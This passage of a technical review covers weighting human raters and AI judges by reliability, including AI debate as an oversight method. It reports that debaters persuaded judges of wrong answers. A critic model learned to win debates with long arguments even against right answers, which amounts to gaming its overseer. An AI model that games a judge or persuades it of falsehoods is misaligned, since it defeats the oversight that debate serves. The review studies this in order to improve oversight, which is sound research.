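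*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) models rater noise differently. Each rater follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with probability q and otherwise picks at random. The two models differ most on easy comparisons. When the responses are ten points apart, a rater with β = 0.41, who has trouble seeing small differences, is right 98% of the time. A rater with q = 0.2 is right only 60% of the time, because they pick at random on 80% of comparisons.

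### Reliability weights in trained models

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues tested a method that uses both a weighted label and a multiplier. They estimate each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement among raters, without known answers, and use it to infer whether the true preference is A, B or a tie. They drop the ties. For the rest, they calculate P, the share of the votes for A when each vote counts in proportion to its rater's reliability, and then

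consistency = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The multiplier on the loss is ½ (1 + tanh(consistency/λ)), where λ is a constant. If λ is 1, a unanimous comparison gets 0.88 and a 3-to-2 vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. The close vote therefore keeps 58% of the influence of the unanimous one, where ordinary training would give them the same.

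Huang and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on two datasets that have several ratings for each comparison. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons and identifies its 227 raters. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't identify its raters, so they treated each of the six positions a rating can appear in as a separate rater. The table shows how often, in percent, the models' responses beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks after direct preference optimisation (DPO). The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for response length.

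| Model and data | Benchmark | Before DPO | DPO, equal weights | DPO, reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3 | 35.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 36.9 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 74.4 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 36.9 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
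| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1 | 44.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.9 |

The weights helped in seven of the eight rows, usually by two or three points. But on HelpSteer2, ordinary DPO made the models worse in three of the four rows, and in two of those the weighted version still scored below the model before training.

Most of the gain came from the inferred labels. For Llama on MultiPref, using them without the multiplier gave 37.5 and 45.4 on the two benchmarks, while using the multiplier without them gave 35.8 and 42.5, about the same as ordinary DPO. But the inferred labels also reduced the amount of training data, because the share of comparisons dropped as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Removing the comparisons that raters felt least sure about gave 36.1 and 45.2, so some of the benefit is available without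 reliability estimates. Isolating the effect of the weights would require dropping the same number of close votes under equal weighting.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, turn reliability into a soft label for each vote. Let η be the rater's reliability and p the probability that the model in training gives to the rater's choice being the better one. The chance that the vote is correct is

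w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

and the rater's next η is the average w of his votes. Suppose Rater 2, with η = 0.6, picks B when the model gives B only 30%. Then w is 39%. An ordinary label would pull the model from 30% towards 100%, but this one pulls it only towards 39%. (Cao and colleagues write that a very low w reverses the direction of training. With DPO, their formula implies this only for raters with η below one half, since w is otherwise always larger than p.)

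On MultiPref, the method raised Llama's length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. These gains are weaker evidence for weighting raters than they seem, because the method also helped on a dataset with no rater identities. Cao and colleagues treated all of that dataset's labels as one person's, and DPO still gained 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. With only one rater, the method could not weight some raters above others, so those gains must have come from treating individual labels as possibly wrong. The method also gives raters more weight when they agree with the model, which is a drawback if their ratings are meant to correct the model.

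### Raters who use the scale differently

Some raters rarely give a score above 60 out of 100, and others rarely go below it. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such habits instead of rewarding accuracy. The method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, takes the reward model's score r and predicts rater j's score as

score = a_j × r + b_j

The offset b_j is higher for generous raters, and the slope a_j is larger for those who spread their scores widely. With few ratings, a rater's own slope and offset are unreliable, so Raj moves them towards the average of all raters:

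adjusted slope = ω × own slope + (1 − ω) × average slope

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true slopes across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's slope. If V is three times τ², then ω is 0.25, and a rater whose own slope is 20 in a pool that averages 10 gets an adjusted slope of 12.5. The offset is adjusted the same way.

Raj tested this on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a dataset of people from 75 countries who scored AI responses from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting a rater's held-out scores was 25.5 points when all raters shared one slope and offset. It fell to 23.7 when each rater had their own, and to 23.3 when those were adjusted, which is 8.6% lower than with the shared slope and offset. The correction began to help once a rater had given five scores.

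Most of this came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. An offset cancels out when the same rater compares two responses, and a positive slope can't change their order. The method therefore left the share of correctly predicted preferences unchanged at 68.3%, as Raj proves it must. It can still improve training that uses the size of the scores. Raj also relabelled comparisons with the corrected scores and retrained two language models on them. Their accuracy on comparisons by unseen raters rose by 9 and 13 points, though the 9-point gain comes from a single run.

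Predictions became worse for 28% of raters. People with unusual views and few ratings are most at risk, because the method pulls their estimates most strongly towards the average. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately where their views matter for policy. On PRISM, slopes differed mainly because raters had different values, and much less because of careless scoring.

### Consistency as a stand-in for accuracy

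Many preference questions have no correct answer to score a rater against, but a rater who has a real preference should at least give the same answer twice. In *Position* (April 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues proposed checking whether raters' answers stay the same over time, when the wording changes, when the order of the responses changes, and across different items about the same value. Developers could then exclude raters who fail these checks or give them less weight.

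Existing datasets contain many inconsistent ratings. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, a rater gave 100 to one request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another that differed mainly in wording. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

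Ghafouri and colleagues also removed the least consistent PluriHarms raters, which changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. These results don't show that the new verdicts are better. A rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so the link between consistency and severity may partly reflect how people use the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model with consistency weights, and they call the effect on reward models an open question.

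Weighting raters by consistency rather than by agreement with others lets someone with an unusual but settled view keep their weight. But consistency can't detect a rater who reliably makes the same mistake, or one who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", so it is better for finding careless raters than for ranking careful ones.

### How weighting can silence a minority

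Scoring raters on their past accuracy makes sense for facts, code and arithmetic. But two raters who disagree about tone or politics may both be reporting their preferences correctly, and then a low score measures only how unusual a rater's preferences are.

Suppose ten raters judge 20 comparisons. In ten of these, one response contains a factual error, which every rater notices. In the other ten, the responses differ only in tone, and seven raters always prefer the warmer response while three always prefer the blunter one. The organiser has no known answers, so scores each rater by agreement with the majority. The seven score 20 out of 20 and the three score 10 out of 20, about what coin tossing would score. With one success and one failure added to each record, as in Li's experiments, each of the seven gets a log-odds weight of 3.04 and each of the three gets 0.

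The three raters now have no influence on any judgment, even about factual errors, which they never missed. After weighting, a reward model trained on the separate votes would learn that a rater has a 100% chance of preferring the warmer response, instead of the 70% it would learn under equal weighting.

If 15 of the 20 comparisons had been about tone, the three raters would have agreed with the majority only five times and received a weight of −0.98. The negative weight would reverse their votes, so a vote for bluntness would count as a vote for warmth, and a vote against a factual error would count in favour of the error. The same would happen if the developer's staff were the standard and liked warm responses.

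*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that deliberately reverses votes in this way. It learns the scores together with each rater's noise parameter, which can be negative. In simulations with three reliable raters and one saboteur who tended to prefer the worse option, it recovered the right scores in all 200 runs and reversed the saboteur's votes. With one reliable rater and three saboteurs, it never recovered the right scores and learned the reverse. Hosseini and colleagues call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". The formula can't do better by itself, because reversing every score and every noise parameter leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. A person with the opposite taste also votes exactly as a saboteur would.

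### Separating questions with a right answer

One reply is to use track records only for questions with correct answers. A developer could weight raters by accuracy on mathematics, code and checkable facts, and keep the full spread of opinion on everything else. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a similar approach to training a reward model. It treats labels that logically contradict one another as errors and removes them from the training data, but it preserves differences of judgment because it has the model predict a range of possible scores instead of a single one.

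It isn't always obvious which kind of question a rater is answering. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed only in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A known-answer item that accepted only one date would therefore penalise raters for their perspective.

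Raters' explanations can help distinguish errors from differences in values. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people label each social-media post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlight the words that led them to their label. On posts that split raters between "hateful" and "offensive", the highlights of raters who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of raters who chose the same label (0.59 against 0.57, where 1 means identical). Careless reading should have led raters who disagreed to highlight different words. They seem instead to have noticed the same things but disagreed about what counts as hateful, although three labels per post can't rule out some carelessness.

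A single comparison can also mix the two kinds of question, as when one response is more accurate and the other is kinder. The developer can then ask for separate ratings, so that a rater's record on accuracy could affect only his accuracy ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses on five qualities. The ratings on different qualities sometimes conflicted. Of the responses people rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 21% as toxic.

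### Weighting what remains after politics

Separate questions don't help if a rater's politics affects what he calls accurate. Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X write and rate corrections to posts, deals with this statistically. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add rater weights to its model. They predict rater i's score for note j as

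score = average + generosity_i + sensitivity_i × quality_j + leaning_i × slant_j

The last term accounts for a note's support from raters who share its politics. It fully explains the ratings of a partisan who approves of every note from his own side, so he gets a sensitivity near zero and hardly affects the quality estimates. Someone with equally strong politics who marks down bad notes from his own side keeps his influence. The existing system gives everyone a sensitivity of 1.

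On 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the weighted model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy on widely rated notes. Nobody knows the true quality of these notes, so "accuracy" here means how soon an estimate settles, and it could settle on the wrong value. In simulated data, where the true quality was known, the weighted model's estimates were much closer to it than the existing model's when some raters were bad.

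This is the most convincing way to combine track records with disagreement about values, but it depends on identifying what raters disagree about. Goyal and colleagues use one political dimension, on the grounds that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Tastes in AI responses may vary in many ways at once, and a minority that differs in a way the model leaves out would still look insensitive to quality.

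### Modelling groups separately

A developer can also score raters against people who share their values. In the example above, the three raters who like blunt responses always agree with one another, so each would have a perfect record within that group. A careless fourth member would still receive less weight. The developer could then train a reward model for each group, or one model that takes the group as an input.

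Ali and colleagues found differences that such models could capture. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Language models trained on different groups' ratings also differed by three to five percentage points on these qualities. But people within each group disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raj found that only gender, of six personal characteristics, was reliably linked to how raters used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. Grouping people by how they rate may therefore work better than grouping them by demographics, although it requires many ratings from each person.

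Separate models also raise the question of how to combine them. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier with a separate output for each of 106 raters, then averaged the outputs. Averaging removed most of what the separate outputs had learned, so on posts that divided the raters, the averaged verdict matched a minority label 31% of the time, compared with 29% for a classifier trained on majority labels.

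### Choosing whom to represent

On questions of taste, a rater's weight can represent how many people the rater stands for rather than the rater's quality. Liu and colleagues argue that the central problem is deciding what to estimate, which could be the average preference, that of a subgroup, that of each person, or a compromise that protects everyone. If half of a system's users like blunt responses but only three of the ten raters do, each of those three should count 2.3 times as much as each of the other seven. Pollsters correct unrepresentative samples in the same way.

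Several methods already work like this. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes one that weights models of different communities by their share of the population. In jury learning, which Muhumuza and colleagues suggest testing next on contested posts, the developer chooses the make-up of a panel of modelled raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests that researchers could give raters from minority groups higher quality scores on tasks such as detecting hate speech. The case for doing so is that the people a post attacks have the most at stake, but calling this a quality score hides that it is a decision about whose view should prevail.

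Weighting raters equally is also a decision about whom to represent, since the result reflects whoever happened to sign up. Using majority labels then discards the minority's votes. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on majority votes. However, there were 5,475 ratings of only 1,761 responses, so the model trained on every rating also had about three times as many training examples.

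Representation works best if the system doesn't have to choose a single winner. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, and training on one winner would discard the others. However, people accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would have produced about the same result (80%). The study does show that people often accept several answers when they can, which a forced choice between A and B can't record.

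## Weighting the verdicts of AI debates

When two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge, the verdict depends on the judge, the debaters and the rules. A developer could keep a record of how often the judge is right, how often each debater wins, or how reliable a debate format is on a given type of question. None of the debate experiments below tests whether weighting verdicts by such a record makes them more accurate. Carro and colleagues come closest, but they weight by the judges' stated confidence. The case for weighting verdicts by track record therefore rests on probability theory and on experiments that had other aims.

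### A judge's two error rates

In many debates one system proposes an answer, another criticises it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The judge can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. An acceptance is 2.25 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one (0.9/0.4), so it adds 0.81 to the log-odds that the answer is right. A rejection is six times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one (0.6/0.1), so it subtracts 1.79. If half the answers are right, the judge's accuracy is 75%, and the ordinary log-odds weight would be 1.10 for every verdict, which overweights acceptances and underweights rejections.

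The judge's accuracy also depends on what share of the answers it judges are right. This judge is correct 87% of the time when 90% of the answers are right, but only 69% of the time when 30% are. Its error rate on right answers and its error rate on wrong answers are unchanged between the two cases.

Real AI judges can be much more lopsided. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Since only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with exactly those rates would be right 91% of the time and get an ordinary weight of 2.3, but its acceptances should get a weight of only 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback and rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback. Its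 accuracy was lower, at about 82%, but its acceptances should get a weight of 0.59. Ranking judges by accuracy would favour the ones that accept nearly everything.

The same problem appears in research on debate, when an AI system argues for its own answer. In *consultancy*, the usual baseline for debate, one system argues for an answer without an opponent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that when the consultant chose which answer to defend, it convinced judges equally often whether it was right or wrong. A judge's acceptance under those conditions therefore has a log-odds value of zero. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the first system was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

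A judge's record in consultancy is therefore weak evidence about its verdicts after a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared the two formats on code and logic problems. In the three model pairings where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. If the judge in the first example accepted 31% of wrong answers instead of 40%, the value of its acceptances would rise from 0.81 to 1.07.

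### Several verdicts on one answer

Let a be the share of right answers that a judge accepts and b the share of wrong ones. If the judges err independently, their verdicts combine as

log-odds that the answer is right = log(prior odds) + sum of log(a/b) over judges who accept − sum of log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) over judges who reject

Suppose three judges each accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are right. If two accept an answer and one rejects it, the log odds that it is right are 0.81 + 0.81 − 1.79, or −0.17. The answer has only a 46% chance of being right, but a majority vote would accept it. The prior odds matter too. If 90% of the proposer's answers are right, an answer that a single judge rejects still has a 60% chance of being right.

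Jain and colleagues found a similar rule by trial. They marked feedback as invalid if enough of the 14 judges rejected it, and a threshold of four worked best. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. For 14 independent judges with rates of 96% and 25%, the formula would require three rejections.

Repeated verdicts from one model, however, are nearly identical. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same model to judge each item several times. For models in the Qwen3 family, the correlation between errors in these repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. At 0.94, five votes are equivalent to 1.05 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

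If the judge with rates of 90% and 40% accepted an answer eight times, the formula would give the answer a 99.8% chance of being right. But if the eight votes only repeat one judgment, they support just 69%. Changing the prompt isn't enough to make the votes independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 judge configurations and reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 were worth about 2.6 independent judges. None of these correlations comes from judging debates, where they could be higher because every judge reads the same transcript and one misleading argument can fool them all.

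The only weighted panels in these debate experiments are those of Carro and colleagues. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology, and the researchers pooled people's verdicts in small groups. The figures are percentages of correct group verdicts:

| Pooling rule | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

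The debate added 19.4 points under both rules, and the weights added 2.8 points both before and after it. These percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups, which would mean the weights changed the score by two groups. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody had a track record to use for weighting instead of stated confidence.

Carro and colleagues also let judges discuss a debate before voting again. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. Some researchers call this kind of discussion "debate". Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, had AI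 judges exchange arguments and then take an equally weighted majority vote, which was more accurate than voting without discussion. An organiser who wants a track record for each judge should score the verdict it gives before any discussion, since later verdicts partly reflect the other judges' opinions.

The organiser should also keep the raw replies. In Yang and colleagues' debate tests, the software counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A without logging it. Some pairs of judges appeared to gain about 30 points from debating, but nobody can tell how much of that came from the arguments and how much from miscounted replies.

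### How well debate works on different tasks

A developer could weight debate verdicts by how reliable they have been on each type of question, rather than scoring judges one at a time. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models of varying strength judged. On the three reading tasks, the debaters quoted from an article that the judge could not see. Every judge except the weakest was more accurate after a debate than when answering alone without the article. But judges were more accurate still when they read the article themselves instead.

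The benefit of debate mostly disappeared on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the debaters had no hidden text to reveal. GPT-3.5 judged better with debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse. Much of the improvement on the reading tasks therefore probably came from access to evidence rather than better judgment.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on questions where people already held strong views. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, judged 121 factual claims as true or false. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, while in consultancy a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Each format had 448 sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from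 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. These final accuracies give a verdict a log-odds weight of 0.85 after debate and 0.41 after consultancy.

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. It beat consultancy by 15.2 points for the mainstream group, mainly because consultancy lowered their accuracy, and by 4.7 points for sceptics, a difference that could easily be chance. AI judges with the same debate format were 69.8% accurate, or 78.5% when the researchers gave them personas modelled on the human participants. The debaters had sources to draw on, as in the reading tasks, so this is further evidence that debate helps when it gives the judge new information.

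The participants judged an average of 8.8 debates each, which is too few to weight them individually. Someone with an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 15 points. Measuring acceptance of true and false claims separately would leave about four debates for each rate and an error of about 22 points. A record for the format is much more precise because it pools everyone's sessions.

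Elasky and colleagues' experiments removed the hidden evidence. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and a critic chose whether to agree with it. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers measured judges by *macro-F1*, which averages separate scores for identifying right and wrong answers, so that a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The second column below gives the gain from debate over consultancy. The last two show how the critic's opening statement changed the share of answers the judge accepted, compared with seeing the answer alone. All the changes are in percentage points:

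| Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | +14.0 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | +14.0 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | +15.7 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

The same debate format on the same programming tasks helped one pair of models a great deal and two others not at all. Even where it helped, it changed the judges' errors in different ways. The Qwen judge had been accepting too many wrong answers, while Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right ones. So a developer can't apply a standard correction for debate to a judge's old error rates.

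Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from the gpt-oss pairing and found that the judge did its own checking in 82% of those that followed consultancy, but in only 31% of those that followed debate. In one case the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge rejected the objection, citing a special case for zero that the program didn't contain.

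Small changes in the set-up also altered the result. Replacing the Qwen judge with the larger Qwen model cut the gain from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did well without a critic. Keeping the original judge but simplifying its instructions cut the gain to 7.3 points. A format's record therefore describes a particular combination of task, debaters, judge and instructions.

A good record on reading tasks does not justify giving debate verdicts extra weight on mathematics, and a good record on code may not either. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe trial debates on mathematics problems in which models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. A critic could expose a bad step without showing that the answer was wrong, and the judge had to rule only on the answer. They advise first testing the critic and the judge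 on a small labelled sample of the target questions.

Debate can be useful in mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on judges' verdicts in 2026, its peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Using an answer key for the reward instead raised the peak to 77.3%. But these results measure debate as a training method, with a critic that learned alongside the model. They don't show how much to trust a single verdict on a debate between untrained debaters.

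### Whether a debater's record should count

The argument for using debaters' records is that a verdict partly reflects how well each side argued. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) traced most of the wrong verdicts it examined to the debater on the correct side, who had usually chosen poor quotations. It noted this fault more often than an inattentive judge (67 against 25). If a debater is known to argue badly, its defeat is weak evidence that its answer was wrong.

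A simple model shows how a debater's win record could enter the calculation. Suppose the organiser assigns sides at random and debater A's chance of winning follows the Bradley–Terry formula, where A's lead is s, the difference in skill, plus 1 if A is defending the truth or minus 1 if not. If the debaters are equally skilled, the winner is right 73% of the time. If A has a skill lead of 2, A wins 95% of the time when right and 73% of the time when wrong. In that case, there is only a 57% chance that A is right if A wins, but an 85% chance that the weaker debater is right if they win.

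When debaters don't choose their sides, a win should count for less if the debater has won many debates before, so adding a bonus for past success would push the verdict in the wrong direction. A debater's record can directly support its answer only if the debater chose that answer, and then the relevant figure is how often its chosen answers were right. If a proposer's answers have been right 80% of the time, the odds before the debate are 4 to 1 that its next answer is right, whether or not it won the earlier debates.

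A developer who has questions with known answers could also score a critic's decisions to agree or disagree, and treat its next decision as a vote. In the three pairings where debate helped Elasky and colleagues' judges, the judges' macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. Adding the judge's verdict as a second independent vote would count much of the same evidence twice.

The argument against weighting debaters by their records is that debate is supposed to let the better argument win, whoever makes it. If a judge defers to a debater with a good record, that debater can win with a weaker argument, and an unknown critic who finds a real flaw may lose. Judges may also already take reputation into account. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the researchers told judges to work out which answer was correct by any means, so the judges' decisions depended on what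 they believed about the debaters' behaviour and skill. Adding a formal weight would count the same record twice.

Winning a debate depends on persuasion as well as truth. In the 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues gave five debaters separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers, and all five did better with right ones. But having a debater pick the most persuasive of four drafts raised its rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative presentation moved the verdicts of 369 human judges 8.6 points towards the side using it, whether that side was right or wrong.

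The 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues show that a win record can be very misleading. In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write long arguments, which the judge favoured, and won almost every debate even though many of the answers it attacked were right. In a separate test, the researchers used known answers to train the critic. It learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the truth.

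In most of these experiments, both debaters are copies of one model, so the model's overall track record gives neither side an advantage. Only separate track records for the proposer and critic roles could affect the verdict, and those would have to come from debates under the same rules.

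## Estimating reliability when few answers are known

Rahman and colleagues couldn't weight the people in their debate experiment individually, because each had judged only about nine debates. Many overseers' records are not much longer, since known answers are scarce and expensive. Organisers can learn more from a short record, and can even estimate accuracy with no known answers, but only by making assumptions about the overseers.

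### What a short record can show

If a judge is right 70% of the time, its score on 20 known-answer items has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. It will get between 12 and 16 right about 78% of the time. Its log-odds weight should be 0.85, but a score of 12 would give it 0.41 and 16 would give 1.39.

Telling a judge with an accuracy of 75% from one with an accuracy of 70% takes far more items. If the organiser accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard formula gives

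n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05²

or about 1,250 items for each judge. Fewer are enough if both judges see the same items and tend to make the same mistakes, because items that are hard for both cancel out of the comparison. With the average error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found, the number falls to about 760. Shared errors make a panel less accurate, but they make its members easier to rank.

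Badly estimated weights can make a panel less accurate than a simple majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. The organiser scores each judge on 20 items, adds one success and one failure to each record, and calculates log-odds weights. About 45% of the time, one judge will get more weight than the other two combined and decide every question alone. The panel's average accuracy falls to about 74%. But if the judges' true accuracies were 90%, 60% and 60%, weights estimated from 20 items would usually favour the strong judge, and the weighted panel would beat the majority vote's 79%.

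### Shrinking a short record towards the average

A judge who is right on four items out of four has a measured accuracy of 100%, which gives an infinite log-odds weight. The usual remedy is a *Beta prior*, a distribution describing what the organiser believes about a judge's accuracy before scoring it. A Beta(a, b) prior works like an imaginary record of a right answers and b wrong ones. After c right answers out of n, the weight is

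w = log((c + a) / (n − c + b))

Li used a = b = 1, which gives the judge with four out of four a weight of log(5/1), or 1.6.

Under that prior, accuracies of 10% and 90% are equally likely, so a judge with no record gets a weight of zero. An organiser who knows that similar judges are right 70% of the time on average could use Beta(7, 3) instead. A new judge would then start with a weight of 0.85, and getting its first four answers right would raise that to 1.3.

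The imaginary record should be longer when judges' true accuracies differ less. If those accuracies have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, the record should contain about m(1 − m)/s² − 1 items. With an average of 70%, that is about 10 items if the standard deviation is 14 points and about 230 if it is 3 points. With the 230-item record, judges who got 16 and 12 out of 20 would receive weights of 0.89 and 0.81. Pulling estimates toward the average in this way is called *shrinkage*, and Raj applied it to raters' scoring habits. When judges are similar and records are short, it makes the weights nearly equal.

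Limits on error rates serve a similar purpose. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a few human labels and an imperfect AI judge's verdicts to estimate how often a language model fails. Restricting the judge's error rates made the estimates less variable, especially when labels were scarce, but introduced a small bias.

Li reports that a large panel needs few known answers. On RewardBench, the whole panel reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 known answers, while the top five judges needed more than 300. But these figures depend on beta calibration, so they may also result from one-sided labels. The loss fell sharply at around 30 known answers with beta calibration but not with temperature scaling.

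### The forecast combination puzzle

In theory, weighting forecasts by past accuracy should beat a plain average, but economists have long known that it often does worse in practice. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, most explanations attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights.

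Small errors in the weights can cancel the benefit of using unequal ones. Suppose two forecasters make independent, unbiased errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only 4% worse. Weights that are off by 10 percentage points in either direction also give 0.625, so they are no better than equal weights. With normally distributed errors, a mistake of that size is typical after 20 past forecasts, and estimated weights perform as well as equal ones only after roughly 23.

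*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a rival explanation. Economists fit their forecasting models to limited data, and the resulting noise can hide even large differences between two sets of weights, so a test that finds no benefit from weighting may have missed a real one. This noise is less of a problem for AI judges, because nobody fits them to the few known answers used to set the weights. But a comparison of pooling rules on a few hundred items can still miss a gain of one or two points.

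Recent results are mixed on whether learned weights beat equal weights. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network that learned to combine two forecasting methods beat their plain average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. But in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), equal weights did worse than most other methods, in simulations and on real weather forecasts. Cooke's performance weights also beat equal weights on most panels, where the experts differed enormously.

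Weights can also work when the organiser learns them from many problems at once. In the M4 forecasting competition, which had 100,000 series, the second-placed method learned from the whole collection which forecasting models suited which kind of series. When the track record is short, *Forecast combinations* recommends a plain average or weights that ignore correlations between errors. That advice counts against Balasubramanian and colleagues' approach of estimating dependence between AI judges, unless there are many items to estimate it from.

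### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating judges' accuracy without any known answers. It assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent of one another, given the correct answer. Under this assumption, accurate judges agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones.

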